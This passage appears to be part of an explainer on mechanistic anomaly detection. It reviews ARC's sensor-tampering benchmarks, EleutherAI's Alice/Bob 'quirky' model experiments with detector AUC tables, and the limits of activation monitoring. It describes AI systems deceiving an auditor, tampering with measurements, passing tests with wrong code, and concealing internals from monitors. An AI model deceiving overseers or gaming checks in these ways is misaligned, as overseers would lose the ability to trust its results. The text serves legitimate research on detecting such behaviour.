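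The second dataset contains stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. The third contains instructions for rewriting texts. The fourth contains functions that pass their tests but may be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The researchers fine-tuned language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of turning the models into detectors. Partly successful tampering leaves measurements that disagree, as in the third row of the tank's table, while a failure without tampering usually makes them all negative. The researchers therefore trained one probe to recognise cases with inconsistent measurements, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive.

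Each detector's score is its AUC for separating real successes from fake ones. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the inconsistency probe did best but was far from perfect, while a probe trained only on trusted cases tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The inconsistency probe also beat the baselines on the rewriting tasks.

No method beat the baselines on the functions. An ordinary bug in a function can make some tests fail and others pass, so inconsistent test results are not evidence of tampering. The model also predicted individual measurements less well for the functions (AUC 0.77) than for the diamond programs (AUC 0.97). None of the experiments included a system trained to evade the detectors.

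### Experiments with Alice and Bob

Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection used simpler tasks. The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, a language model research group, describes models fine-tuned to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A simple detector distinguished the two cases with an average AUC of 0.95, but it could have done so just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice.

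Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names of each kind. Detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names, then were tested on hard questions with different names. The table gives AUCs for four tasks on which both models had learned the two behaviours. The averages cover all the detectors, and the researchers identified the best results only after the test.

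| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all tasks and models. The population task also contained an accidental shift, because the correct answer was always "true" for easy questions and always "false" for hard ones.

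Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so in some test cases both characters give the same correct output. These cases most closely resemble sensor tampering. On them, one detector had an AUC of 0.93 with Mistral and 0.81 with Llama, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 where the answers differed. The activations therefore contained information that the answers did not. However, this detector had also trained on unlabelled test data. The characters' names also still differed, so the detector may have responded to the model's representation of Bob-like names instead of the faulty rule.

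EleutherAI also tried more mechanistic features, such as estimates of how much each internal component affected the answer, but according to *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, these did not consistently beat detectors that used activations alone. Combining several activation-based detectors may not help much either, because their scores had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they tended to fail in the same places. *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

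*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that progress is difficult because current tools can identify which internal features are active, but not which mechanisms in the network's parameters are in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to try to compare mechanisms more directly. These functions measure how much two examples depend on the same parameters. The method looks for outputs that depend on mechanisms absent from a trusted set.

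The direction of an internal change can also be more informative than its size. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested a detector that measured how much fine-tuning had changed a model's activations on each prompt. Projecting the change onto different directions could separate causes that the total change could not. Fault isolation similarly uses the pattern of residuals instead of their total size.

ARC still hopes to find mechanistic explanations, but in mid-2026 an ARC researcher described anomaly detection as an optional part of its programme and mostly "on the back burner". Nobody had turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable for neural networks.

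### Are activations an independent measurement?

The argument about identical readings applies only to the data a monitor receives, so giving the monitor access to the world model's activations can help. Two plans may lead to the same camera images but different calculations inside the model. An accurate model may also need to represent tampering in some form to predict the inconsistent images that follow when tampering only partly succeeds.

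But a network calculates its activations from its inputs, so they contain no information about the current state of the vault that the inputs lack. Unlike a measuring stick, which adds new information from the tank, activations only make existing information easier to use. In ARC's example, that information is in the proposed plan, which people may be unable to interpret. Suppose instead that an intruder the model has no data about replaces the diamond with a replica. The model predicts by its normal mechanism that the diamond will stay, and the cameras show it in place, so monitoring the activations won't reveal the theft.

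The activations may also come from the system under suspicion. Training can change them, as it did when Wong and colleagues' probe lost nearly half its recall. Deliberate concealment could be worse. The ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing it after training would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record the network's structure as training creates it.

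Activations are therefore useful extra data, but they are not independent the way a separate sensor is. A separately trained, frozen world model would be a better source than the policy's activations, but it could still receive the same false inputs as the policy. Someone would therefore have to open the vault occasionally and test the diamond.
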